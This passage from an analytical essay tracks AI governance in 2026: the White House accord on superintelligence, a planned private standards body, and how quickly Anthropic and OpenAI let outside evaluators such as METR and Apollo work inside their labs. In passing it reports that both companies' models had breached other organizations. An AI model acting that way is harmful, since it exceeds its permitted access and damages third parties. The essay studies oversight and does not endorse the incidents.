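Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not set out how evaluators should do their work. President Trump called it "morally binding". As in Seoul, the companies acted together because a government had convened them. Meta signed while still rejecting coordination on safety standards, which suggests that signatories have to do little to comply.

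The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman had promised, since the company could ask outsiders to judge it by the easier commitment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said when it announced the November agreements that they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

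The planned standards body began in July with a proposal from Hassabis, not Amodei, for an organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that their later plan had no government oversight and aimed for a launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

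*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same report, explains the change. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

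They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to competitors. A veteran of the Frontier Model Forum doubted that it would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern. A purely private body would also lack the backing of a regulator, unlike FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, or the nuclear industry's INPO.

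### Comparing the speeds

The table converts several intervals into doublings of METR's time horizon. It uses a doubling time of 131 days for the safety frameworks and four months for the other intervals.

| Interval | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework to OpenAI's | About 3 months | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's safety framework to the Paris deadline | About 17 months | 3.9 |
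| METR's argument against relying on pre-release tests to Anthropic's pledge | About 20 months | 5 |
| Anthropic's pledge to METR's access at Anthropic | 33 days | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's pledge to OpenAI's first agreements | 65 days | 0.5 |

Models' time horizons grew about fifteenfold between the first framework and the Paris deadline, but only by about 45% between Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's agreements. Much of that contrast arises because twelve companies had published frameworks by early March 2025, while only two have embedded evaluators. Measured only by the time until the first rival followed, the lag fell from about 0.7 doublings of time horizon for frameworks to 0.5 for embedded evaluators. At the faster rate of one doubling every 89 days, OpenAI's 65-day lag would also be about 0.7 doublings, so the response may have been no quicker relative to capability than in 2023.

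How fast adoption appears also depends on the starting point. METR had made the case against relying on pre-release tests 20 months before Anthropic's pledge, and Anthropic had hosted an embedded exercise by March 2026. The last two months of adoption were fast, but most of the delay came before them. If the next company takes as long to embed evaluators as Google DeepMind took to publish a framework, it will embed them in about May 2027, about two doublings after the pledge.

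Embedded evaluation also depends on experts, who are scarce. Any number of companies can copy a document, but METR must divide its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI, and each new host would need more experts. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though it uses access and computing credits from developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it hire. But more funding can't quickly increase the number of people who understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has missed. METR's time horizon metric shows that evaluators' tools can fall behind as well.

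Worries about trade secrets are a likelier reason than haste for OpenAI granting less access than it had promised, and those worries will remain however long the companies negotiate. Haste probably was not the cause, because OpenAI took almost twice as long as Anthropic to reach its first agreements, and Anthropic reportedly became more open as talks went on. Some of the frameworks that took 17 months to appear were also much weaker than the early ones.

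Companies can copy a practice before anyone knows whether it works, so fast copying does not answer a more basic part of the timescale objection. OpenAI signed its agreements 32 days after Anthropic announced METR's access, far too soon to know whether embedding evaluators had made Anthropic safer. If the practice turns out to be ineffective, both companies will have adopted it long before finding out. Published findings could shorten that delay, so the disputes over publication matter to the industry as well as to the companies involved.

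### Incidents, rivalry and public attention

Rivalry seems to have prompted OpenAI's promise. For nearly two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made no public promise of employee-like access. Altman then made one on the same day as Amodei. This is close to what believers in safety-minded leaders would predict. But Google, Meta and xAI saw the same example and do not appear to have followed it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that embedded evaluators, had also both disclosed that their models had breached other organizations.

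I think the incidents made the promises valuable and Anthropic's pledge determined their content. Legal pressure may have mattered as well. California sued OpenAI on the day OpenAI signed its four agreements. Negotiations were already under way in October, so the suit can't have started them, but the state had been investigating since September. If Google or Meta embeds evaluators without a serious incident of its own, the case for leadership by example will be much stronger.

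If incidents drove the copying, it could slow when people stop worrying about them. Safety frameworks set a discouraging precedent, because companies stopped publishing them soon after the Paris deadline. In mid-November 2026, much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). OpenAI also dismissed its contact for the Hugging Face investigators, which is a bad sign for a practice that depends on staff who know how to work with outsiders.

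Public attention lasted into December. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace to launch a set of AI principles sponsored by King Charles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles ask developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms but don't aim to shape regulation. The event shows that companies still want to be seen supporting safety. It is weak evidence that they will keep admitting evaluators, since attending a launch is a much smaller commitment than letting outsiders inspect a training run.

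Apollo's four months at OpenAI will provide better evidence. Apollo has not said when the four months will begin, but they are likely to end in 2027, perhaps after public interest has faded. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to renew the arrangement and whether to let Apollo talk to more of its staff.
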